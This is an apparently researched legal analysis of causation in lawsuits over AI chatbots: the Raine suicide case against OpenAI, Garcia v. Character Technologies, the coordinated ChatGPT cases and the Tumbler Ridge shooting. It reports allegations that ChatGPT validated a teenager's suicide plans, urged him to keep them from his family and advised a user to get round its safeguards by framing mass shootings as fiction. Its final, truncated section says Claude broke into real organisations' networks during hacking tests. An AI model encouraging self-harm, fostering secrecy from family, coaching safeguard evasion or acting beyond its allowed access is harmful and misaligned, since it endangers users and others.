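California's Supreme Court abandoned its proximate-cause jury instruction in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy had drowned in a lake on an outing with another family. The jury found that family's parents negligent but decided their negligence had not proximately caused his death. The court held that the instruction had probably misled the jurors, partly because "proximate" suggests the cause nearest in time or place.

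Under the current standard instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. That sentence restores the but-for test, and judges omit it mainly when two causes, such as two fires, would each have caused the harm alone.

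The Raines allege that the design defects were a substantial factor in Adam's death. This wording helps them because jurors can find OpenAI liable under it even if depression was also a cause. The Raines still have to answer the argument that he would have died anyway.

Causation depends largely on how the harm is defined. Everyone dies eventually, so the legal question is whether a safeguard would have prevented Adam's death at 16, in April 2025. If it would have given him another two years, its absence was a cause of his death, although the amount of time lost might affect the damages. The complaint also indicates that he had spoken of a date in August, which suggests that his death that night was not inevitable.

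### What Barker v. Lull shifts to the maker

The Raines' design-defect claim has an advantage that the Benavides plaintiffs lacked. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a man hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground, the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. He can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or he can show that its design caused his injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury weighs how grave and likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The court put the burden on the maker because the maker usually has most of the evidence about its design choices.

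In the Raine case, OpenAI would have to justify designing ChatGPT to continue the conversation. It could argue that some people were helped by conversations that a stricter system would have ended, and that flagging systems produce false alarms. But it would need data to support these arguments, and if the evidence were evenly balanced, the Raines would win on this question.

The consumer-expectation route may be harder. The Raines say nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him plan a suicide. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited this route to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Most jurors know what they expect from a chatbot but may not know what it can recognize.

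Under *Barker*, the plaintiff must still prove that the design caused the injury. But California courts have been more lenient than the *Grimstad* court about what counts as proof. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a bus passenger was thrown from a seat that had no handrail within reach. The trial judge ended the case, but the California Supreme Court reversed, holding that jurors could use common experience to decide whether a rail would have helped her.

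The court had gone further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son drowned, unseen, in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no warning sign, which the law required in place of one. The court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Grimstad's widow lost because she lacked this kind of evidence.

The Raines would have difficulty relying on *Haft* because the chat logs preserve much of what happened. *Haft* also involved a violated safety statute, and some other plaintiffs are closer to it on that point. According to a motion by the plaintiffs' lawyers, summarized in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of eight early cases plead negligence per se, meaning that breaking a statute itself counts as a breach of duty. The motion cites California's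 criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. A court would first have to accept that a company can break such laws through its software.

### Would he have found the same elsewhere?

OpenAI's point about other sources is strongest for facts. A determined person can find information about suicide methods online or in libraries. If ChatGPT had supplied only facts, refusing to provide them might have changed little. The definitions in some new AI statutes reflect a similar idea by excluding harm from publicly available information.

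The Raines allege that ChatGPT did more than give Adam information. They say it answered him personally, validated his plans and urged him to keep them from his family. Even if a refusal would have sent him to a website for the same information, the website could not have replied to him personally or discouraged him from speaking to his mother.

Researchers can partly test how another chatbot might have responded by putting the same questions to different systems. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), writing in *Psychiatric Services*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as the riskiest, but they differed widely on the rest. Claude had about twice ChatGPT's odds of answering directly, and Gemini about a tenth. A user who went elsewhere might therefore have found a stricter or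 a looser system. However, the study used isolated questions, and GPT-4o's weakness was in long conversations.

It also matters whether Adam used the other sources or merely could have. If he had already learned the same facts from a website, that website and ChatGPT might be like the two fires, each enough alone to burn the house. Under a strict but-for test, even a website he never visited could defeat the claim if, without ChatGPT, he would certainly have used it and died the same night. Under Wright's NESS test it would not, because only conditions that actually existed can belong to a sufficient set. Jurors in California will probably hear the but-for version, so the Raines need evidence that a refusal would have delayed or deterred him.

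### Would he have died anyway?

Research on interrupted attempts offers some of that evidence. Richard Seiden (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one California site between 1937 and 1971. Decades later, about 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves, most of whom had received hospital care. Within a year, a median of about 16 percent harmed themselves again without dying, and about 2 percent died by suicide. After more than nine years, about 7 percent had died by suicide.

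These figures contradict the common belief that a suicidal person who is stopped will keep trying until he dies. If the 2 percent figure applied to Adam, he would have had a 98 percent chance of not dying by suicide in the following year. His risk would have had to be 25 times the average to reach 50 percent.

His risk was probably well above average. His parents say he had made four attempts in two weeks, and people with repeated recent attempts are at higher risk than people with one. But some of that risk may have come from the alleged defect. The Raines say that ChatGPT supplied information he used in his first attempt and then encouraged him. If so, we cannot assume he would have made the later attempts without the defect, just as we could not assume McGee would have looked down without Autopilot.

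The bigger gap is that the people in Seiden's study were physically stopped and most people in the hospital studies got treatment, whereas a chatbot's refusal only interrupts a conversation. The Raines therefore have to prove both that a safeguard would have led to a real interruption and that Adam would have survived once interrupted. If the second had a 90 percent chance, the first would need a chance of at least 56 percent for the combined probability to exceed one half. The research supports the second fairly strongly. For the first, the best candidate is an alert to a parent, because it could have led to the kind of care that the studies describe. A refusal to discuss methods would have had to work by delaying an attempt. There is good evidence from other settings that delay saves lives, but it mostly concerns access to physical means, not information.

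### When suicide is a superseding cause

Even if a jury finds that ChatGPT's design was a factual cause of Adam's death, OpenAI can argue that his suicide was a superseding cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation, except when the defendant had impaired the person's judgment or had the person in its care.

The main California authority is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a decision of the state's Court of Appeal. It held that when a defendant negligently causes a mental condition that leads to suicide, the suicide is a superseding cause if the person understood what he was doing and could have controlled it, but not if he acted on an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

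This distinction may be one reason the Raines' amended complaint accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct. But the Raines would need to show more than that OpenAI chose to relax a safety rule, because that choice is different from intending a user to suffer.

The other route to liability is a duty to prevent the suicide itself. A hospital that knows a patient is likely to harm himself must take reasonable care to stop him, so it can't escape liability by blaming the suicide it had a duty to prevent. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to church counselors who had no professional or custodial relationship with a suicidal young man.

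OpenAI will presumably argue that it has even less control over its users than a pastor has over a parishioner. The Raines can reply that a pastor's counseling was not a product, and that ChatGPT had a record of Adam's attempts and supplied some of the means of planning them. Foreseeable use also matters in strict product liability, and OpenAI's rules on self-harm show that it foresaw this use.

In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide. A California appeals court dismissed the claim on free-speech grounds and because Osbourne and the record company could not have foreseen that a particular listener would kill himself. The songs were the same for everyone, and nobody at the record company knew who was listening. ChatGPT wrote its replies for Adam in response to what he had disclosed, so the foreseeability part of *McCollum* is much less useful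 to OpenAI than the free-speech part.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first American court to consider a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide dealt with these issues only at the pleading stage. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. Garcia sued the company behind the service, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to continue.

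At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Garcia had to allege a plausible link between the design and the death, but she did not have to prove it or rule out other explanations. Conway found it enough that the defendants had allegedly released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control. The ruling shows that a court need not dismiss such a case merely because the death was a suicide. It does not indicate how a jury would weigh prior illness or other sources.

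The decision also affects which counterfactual a plaintiff should choose. The companies argued that chatbot output is protected speech. According to Futurism, Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. Claims that the app should have checked users' ages or alerted a parent clearly concern design, whereas a claim that the chatbot should have said something different is closer to a complaint about speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether a chatbot is a "product" as still an open question after the ruling.

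The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project stressed that Google had to remain in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google substantially helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers. The parties settled before any court ruled on causation, so the Raines have no causation finding from that case to use.

### The coordinated California cases

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, joined 12 lawsuits, including the Raines', as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination puts similar state cases before one judge, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases, including any further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge took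 over.

The cases raise different causation questions. Of the eight in the original petition, The Volokh Conspiracy lists five over deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three plaintiffs survived. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the alleged harms as reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and providing information about self-harm methods. A plaintiff with delusions does not face the argument that suicide was a superseding cause, but must show that the illness would not have developed anyway. An alert to parents would not help a 48-year-old man. If the judge tries a few cases first to guide the rest, as often happens in mass litigation, a finding about feasibility could apply to other plaintiffs, but a finding about what one teenager would have done could not.

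*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported from a July 24 hearing that there were about two dozen cases and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs on August 4 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Tech Justice Law Project and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14. The group expects them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* profiled on December 1. As of early December 2026, no ruling on duty, defect or causation in the coordinated cases appears to have been published.

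Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on the same day in October. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims that the product was safe. A state that seeks penalties for deceiving consumers generally doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, so these cases may succeed without answering the causal question the Raines face.

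A man who had used ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate is suing in the coordinated proceeding, and a separate federal suit concerns his own death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the federal suit because claims over violence to others differ from claims over suicide. OpenAI cannot argue that the mother's own choice was a superseding cause of her death, but it can argue that her son's crime was. The Tumbler Ridge shooting raised the question of whether a company must warn the police about a user who threatens others.

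### Safeguards added after a death

OpenAI changed ChatGPT after Adam died. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that OpenAI published a post about helping users in distress on the day the Raines sued. In the post, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that can alert a parent to signs of acute distress.

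Courts are wary of treating such changes as an admission of fault for two reasons. A company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe, and companies might hesitate to make improvements if every one became evidence against them. The second reason resembles Hand's concern with incentives, applied to the period after the accident.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Judges may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The same rule applied in Benavides to evidence of Tesla's later one-week suspension.

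California's Evidence Code has a similar ban, but it mentions only negligence and "culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminum alloy gearbox, and the maker had switched to iron after his accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because his claim was for strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unchanged just to keep evidence out of one trial, since that would risk many more injuries and lawsuits.

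| Purpose of the evidence | California state court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| To prove negligence | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| To prove a design defect under strict liability | Allowed | Not allowed |
| To prove that a disputed safeguard was feasible | Allowed | Allowed |

The Raines plead both negligence and strict liability, so a judge might admit the parental controls for one claim and tell jurors to ignore them for the other, which is difficult to do. The same change to ChatGPT could also be admissible in the suit by the mother's estate but not in the suit over her son's death, or the reverse, because federal courts usually apply their own evidence rules even when state law governs the claim.

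Both rules cover only measures taken after the harm in question. One of the coordinated cases, *Gray v. OpenAI*, concerns a man who died in late 2025, after the September changes, so those changes were already part of the product he used. OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it was taking care, or the family could cite them against OpenAI if the new safeguards failed in the way the old ones had.

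Where a court admits the evidence, it is much better proof of feasibility than of causation. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In the recall formula, with r₀ and r₁ as the rates of bad answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, 1 − r₁/r₀ is 0.52, just above the more-likely-than-not threshold. But that would be the chance of preventing a death only if deaths fell in proportion to bad answers, and nobody has shown that they do. A user in Adam's position received thousands of answers, and one bad answer may have mattered far more than the rest.

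## Tumbler Ridge and the police report OpenAI did not make

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government says another 27 people were wounded. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content without telling the police.

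The Raines argue that OpenAI should have alerted a parent, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue mainly that it should have reported Van Rootselaar to the police. Whether a report would have prevented the shooting depends on what officers, judges and relatives would have done with it, and on what Van Rootselaar would have done next.

### What OpenAI has confirmed and what the plaintiffs allege

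OpenAI has confirmed that it identified the shooter's account in June 2025, banned it, and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices Tumbler Ridge. It decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was then a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The shooter opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police. He could have written this and still believed that a call would not have helped.

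OpenAI told the Canadian government in late February that it had loosened its threshold for police referrals and would have referred the June 2025 account under the new one. This is good evidence that a report was feasible, though evidence rules on later safety measures limit how the plaintiffs can use it.

The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had urged managers to call the police. British Columbia alleges in its own suit that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

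Other allegations concern ChatGPT's replies. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. These reports suggest a different precaution OpenAI could have taken, making ChatGPT refuse such requests, and a different causal account, in which ChatGPT helped her.

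### The lawsuits so far

Several families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in northern California. In September, 30 more plaintiffs brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, as The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported. The province filed its own suit on September 21, arguing that one call "could have prevented the tragedy".

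OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No decision on the motions appears to have been published by December 5, 2026.

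On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs sealed, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything. The ruling concerns public access to court records and doesn't indicate whether the claims will survive.

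British Columbia has also called a coroner's inquest, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026). An inquest jury there can recommend changes but cannot assign legal responsibility, so its role is closer to the NTSB's than to a court's. The inquest does not appear to have reported yet.

### From a report to no attack

The but-for test requires that a report would, more likely than not, have prevented the attack, which is harder to show than that it could have. For a report to have prevented it, the police would have had to act on the report, and their action would have had to keep Van Rootselaar away from guns or from the town until February.

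The police would probably have taken a report seriously, because they already knew her. Officers had visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had apprehended her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also seized guns from the home. The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) adds that she had spent time in an institution after setting her room on fire. OpenAI did not have this history, and a report would have let the police consider it alongside the chats.

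Even so, authorities sometimes fail to act on reports. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. Staff at the tip line never passed the call to the local office, and about six weeks later he killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida. But a 2021 U.S. Secret Service study examined 67 school attack plots that were stopped, often because someone who noticed warning signs reported them. The study includes only plots that failed, so it can't show how often reports work.

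Under Canadian law, officers could have seized firearms without a warrant if they reasonably believed that someone's access to them endangered anyone, and a judge could then have banned that person from having guns for up to five years. Anyone, including a relative, could also have asked for an emergency ban of up to 30 days, but that alone would have expired long before February. Van Rootselaar's firearms licence had already lapsed in 2024, so a ban on her alone would have changed little. An order making the rest of the household store its guns elsewhere would have done more.

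Police had seized guns from the home a couple of years before the attack, but the guns were returned after a successful court petition. The plaintiffs can argue that new threats would have changed the judge's mind, and a defence lawyer told Global News that owners very rarely get guns back. OpenAI can argue that police and a court had already considered this household, and the guns were still returned.

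Whether a second seizure would have mattered depends on where the guns came from, and the accounts of that are hard to reconcile. Three days after the attack, B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) said police had never seized the shotgun probably used at the home or the main gun used at the school. The school gun's origin was unknown. In October, the FBI filed a complaint containing chats in which Van Rootselaar allegedly planned to use an SKS rifle that police had confiscated and returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reported that the complaint also includes a claim that she stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room.

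These accounts can all be true, because she may have planned to use one gun but used another. Police could have seized the gun used at the school in June 2025 if it was in the family safe then, but a search that month would have missed it if she got it elsewhere that autumn. The RCMP was still withholding details of the guns in late September (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*).

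It is also uncertain what Van Rootselaar would have done after losing access to guns. The FBI complaint supports a charge of conspiracy to murder against James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state who allegedly gave her money and helped her plan (Holliday, 2026, *‘I shot them’*). The most explicit messages between them that have become public date from August 2025 onward. A police visit in June might therefore have diverted her before the plan took shape. But officers would have found much less to act on than two months later, and she would still have had Bryant's encouragement afterward.

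### Why a chain of likely steps can be unlikely

The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a step goes well, assuming that the earlier steps did.

| Step | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| The RCMP matches the report to her and reads it with her file | 90% |
| Officers use their legal powers and don't just talk to her | 80% |
| She loses access to guns, or is in care, until February | 70% |
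| She finds no other way to carry out the attack | 80% |
| All four | 40% |

As with the missing buoy in *Grimstad*, each step is likely, but the probability of all of them together is below one half (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 is about 0.40), so on these figures the plaintiffs would lose. Lowering each figure by ten points reduces the combined probability to 24 percent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 65 percent. Nobody can estimate the individual steps to within ten points, so the arithmetic can't settle the case.

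It also leaves out other ways a report could have helped. The shooter's mother might have locked up the guns after a police visit even if the officers did nothing more, or a doctor might have changed the shooter's treatment. If these routes would have prevented the attack in a fifth of the cases where the main chain failed, the total probability of prevention would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52 percent. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore look for every route by which a report could have worked, while the defense will want jurors to picture a single chain with as many steps as possible.

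Each plaintiff must also prove causation for a particular injury. If a search had removed a rifle but left the shotgun, Van Rootselaar might still have killed her mother and brother, and might have gone to the school with a gun that let her shoot fewer people. In that case, the province could recover less of the attack's costs, but some of the wounded students could still recover in full.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

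Causation matters only if OpenAI had a duty to act. Traditionally, nobody has a legal duty to protect a stranger from a third person, even when a phone call would be enough. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a hospital and its patient.

The California Supreme Court created the best-known exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but they found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

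The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that the duty would reduce patients' confidentiality somewhat, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

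In the Tarasoff case, which people often cite as a reason to call the police, the psychologist did call them and Tarasoff still died. The plaintiffs said he should also have warned her or her family. Her parents settled before trial, so no jury decided whether a warning would have saved her.

It is unclear how far *Tarasoff* helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The same court narrowed it in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The court found no duty to warn the whole neighborhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar's June chats did not name a school or a person, OpenAI will probably cite *Thompson*. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI needed to call only one police detachment, which would have been much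 easier than warning hundreds of families.

OpenAI is also not a therapist. Its reviewers never examined Van Rootselaar, and the company saw only a tiny part of her life. But *Tarasoff* rests partly on the therapist's knowledge of the danger, and here employees had allegedly read the messages and recommended a report. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has already denied a duty to warn in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plan.

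### Liability for someone else's crime

Courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a murder that somebody else chose to commit. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by failing to remove the group's accounts. The justices stressed that the companies had been mostly passive, and that simply failing to stop users from misusing a service does not normally count as helping them. The Court was interpreting an antiterrorism statute, so its decision does not control a negligence claim, but OpenAI can use the same reasoning.

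Courts are more willing to impose liability when a company helps create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a roving disc jockey first. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another driver off the road and killed him, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The claims over ChatGPT's replies are closer to this case than the claims over the report OpenAI did not make are, because OpenAI's own product wrote the replies. But a jury would also have to find that Van Rootselaar would not have attacked without ChatGPT's help, even with Bryant allegedly encouraging her every day.

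If a court found a duty to report, her crime probably would not count as a superseding cause, for the same reason that a theft does not excuse a guard who left the door unlocked. Suicide raises the issue differently, as the Raine case showed, because the person who acted is also the person who died.

### Causation under Canadian law

If OpenAI wins its motions to dismiss, it could end up in a British Columbia court, and even if the case stays in California, the judge might apply British Columbia law. The leading Canadian decision on causation is *Clements v. Clements* (2012). Joan Clements was riding behind her husband, who was speeding on an overloaded motorcycle. A nail fell out of the rear tire, the tire deflated and he crashed, leaving her with a severe brain injury. His expert testified that the crash would probably have happened even with a lighter load and at a lower speed.

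The trial judge thought that science could not show whether the husband's negligence was a but-for cause of Joan Clements's injury, so he let her win by showing that it had materially contributed to the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that approach and ordered a new trial. It held that a plaintiff must normally prove but-for causation on the balance of probabilities, but that judges should apply the test with common sense and without requiring scientific precision. So a judge could infer, without assigning a probability to each step, that a police report would have prevented the harm.

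The court kept an exception for cases with several wrongdoers, such as when two hunters carelessly fire toward someone and one bullet hits, but nobody can tell whose. A plaintiff who cannot show which wrongdoer caused the injury can recover damages from any of them by proving that it would not have happened without the group's carelessness.

This exception covers doubt over which wrongdoer caused the harm. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might try to use it if they could show that the authorities had also been careless, for instance in how they handled the guns. It would be easier to prove that nobody would have died if everyone had acted properly than if only OpenAI had. But most of the doubt here is about whether a report would have led to anything, and *Clements* leaves the plaintiffs to prove that it would have.

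### What the reviewers could have known

A finding of breach depends on what OpenAI's staff could reasonably have foreseen in June 2025. They did not have the August messages, the photographs of guns or the second account. They had several days of chats describing scenarios of gun violence, according to the Wall Street Journal. According to Corley's ruling, the user had also identified herself at some point as a minor struggling with her mental health.

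Jillian Peterson and colleagues, in a 2021 study of 170 American mass shooters, found that nearly half had revealed their plans beforehand. That doesn't show how many people who talk about a shooting will commit one. Lisa Warren and colleagues (2008) followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill someone in the Australian state of Victoria. Within ten years, 44 percent had a further conviction for violence, and 3 percent had one for homicide. Those people had made threats serious enough to bring a conviction. The holder of a flagged ChatGPT account may be writing a novel or venting, so the homicide rate among such users is presumably far lower.

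OpenAI does not appear to have published how many accounts it flags for violence or how many of their owners later attack someone. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how alarming this account looked next to the others reviewers saw that month. The case for singling it out is weaker than it now appears if they banned thousands of similar accounts, and much stronger if staff recommended calling the police about only a few.

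### What a lower threshold would cost

A company can miss fewer attackers by reporting more users, but most of the extra reports will be about people who were never going to hurt anyone. The figures below are invented, for a company whose software catches ten future attackers a year.

| Reporting threshold | Users reported per year | Future attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent attack with a named target | 200 | 4 |
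| Credible plan, even without a date or target | 2,000 | 8 |
| Any sustained talk of violence | 50,000 | 10 |

Hand's formula applies to each change of threshold. Moving from "imminent attack" to "credible plan" adds 1,800 reports and catches four more attackers. Suppose the police stop one attack for every four attackers reported, and each report costs $3,000 in police time and harm to the person reported. The change costs $5.4 million for each attack prevented. U.S. regulators value a life saved at about $13 million, so an attack that kills eight people does more than $100 million of harm, and the lower threshold is clearly worthwhile. Moving on to "any sustained talk" adds 48,000 reports and prevents half an attack on average. That costs $288 million per attack prevented, which is more than the harm avoided.

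OpenAI's revised rules, which no longer depend on the user having discussed a target, means and timing, resemble the middle row. Whether a careful company would have had that rule in June 2025 depends on the real numbers. The answer also depends heavily on the $3,000 figure, and some of the harm from false reports is difficult to price. Armed officers may turn up at the home of a frightened teenager, and people with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with anyone. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had flagged a San Francisco father to the authorities for child abuse imagery because of photographs he took of his sick toddler for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

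OpenAI had some legal reason for a strict threshold. The U.S. Stored Communications Act restricts companies from disclosing users' messages but lets them tell the government about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company that thought the Act covered it might well have reported only imminent threats. This argument weakened somewhat on December 3, when Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

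Companies can also avoid the problem by not monitoring their users' messages. Van Rootselaar and Bryant exchanged their messages on Discord, a chat service, where she allegedly wrote about committing the deadliest school shooting in Canadian history. Discord reported the messages to the RCMP only after the attack. *Arrest in Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about Discord's role in massacre* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports that Discord said it does not proactively scan every private message. The messages appear much more alarming than anything publicly known from the June chats, and reporting them in August might have had a better chance of preventing the attack. But a duty that applies only to companies that know about a threat would cover OpenAI, which reviewed its users' chats, and not Discord, which did not. Courts that want companies to monitor for threats may hesitate to create such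 a duty.

### Judging June 2025 after February 2026

Jurors would read the June chats knowing what happened later. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) ran the classic experiments on how such knowledge affects judgment. In one, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent, although he had asked them to judge its likelihood only from the events beforehand. In another experiment, he asked people who had been told an outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who had not been told did.

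Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested this effect, now called hindsight bias, on the kind of judgment courts make about whether a precaution was necessary. Their participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter in case debris blocked the river and caused a flood. One group decided beforehand, as if at a planning hearing, and 24 percent thought the precaution was necessary. Another group heard the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it. In a third group, a judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

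Later work supports the basic finding. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Jieying Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found a somewhat larger effect. Susan and Gary LaBine (1996) gave people cases like *Tarasoff*, in which a therapist treats a potentially dangerous patient. People who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent, even though the therapist acted the same way in every version.

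Hindsight bias does not affect every legal decision equally. In a 2011 study, Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges whether police had enough evidence to justify a search. The judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew the search had turned up evidence of a crime. They were applying familiar rules built up over many cases, and no such rules exist yet for deciding when a chatbot company should call the police.

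Records from June 2025 would be better evidence than judgments made now. If employees did urge their managers to call the police, they did so eight months before the attack, so hindsight cannot explain their recommendation. The recommendation still would not prove that the managers were careless, because the same employees may have urged reports about many users who never hurt anyone. OpenAI's records of those other recommendations would show how good the employees' judgment was. Laws on presumed causation govern what a court can do when a company withholds such records.

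## The Claude cybersecurity test incidents and re-running the model

Investigators can test how an AI model might have acted in different circumstances by loading the record of what it did, changing one thing and letting it continue from the same point. They can't do this with a person, so nobody can test how Van Rootselaar would have responded to a police visit in June 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method in 2026 after Claude broke into real organizations' computers during tests of its hacking ability.

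The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data on a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers use them to find out how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its public products, because those filters would have hidden what the models could do. A partner company, Irregular, built the simulated networks. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but neither company had noticed a configuration mistake that left the connection open.

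### The four break-ins

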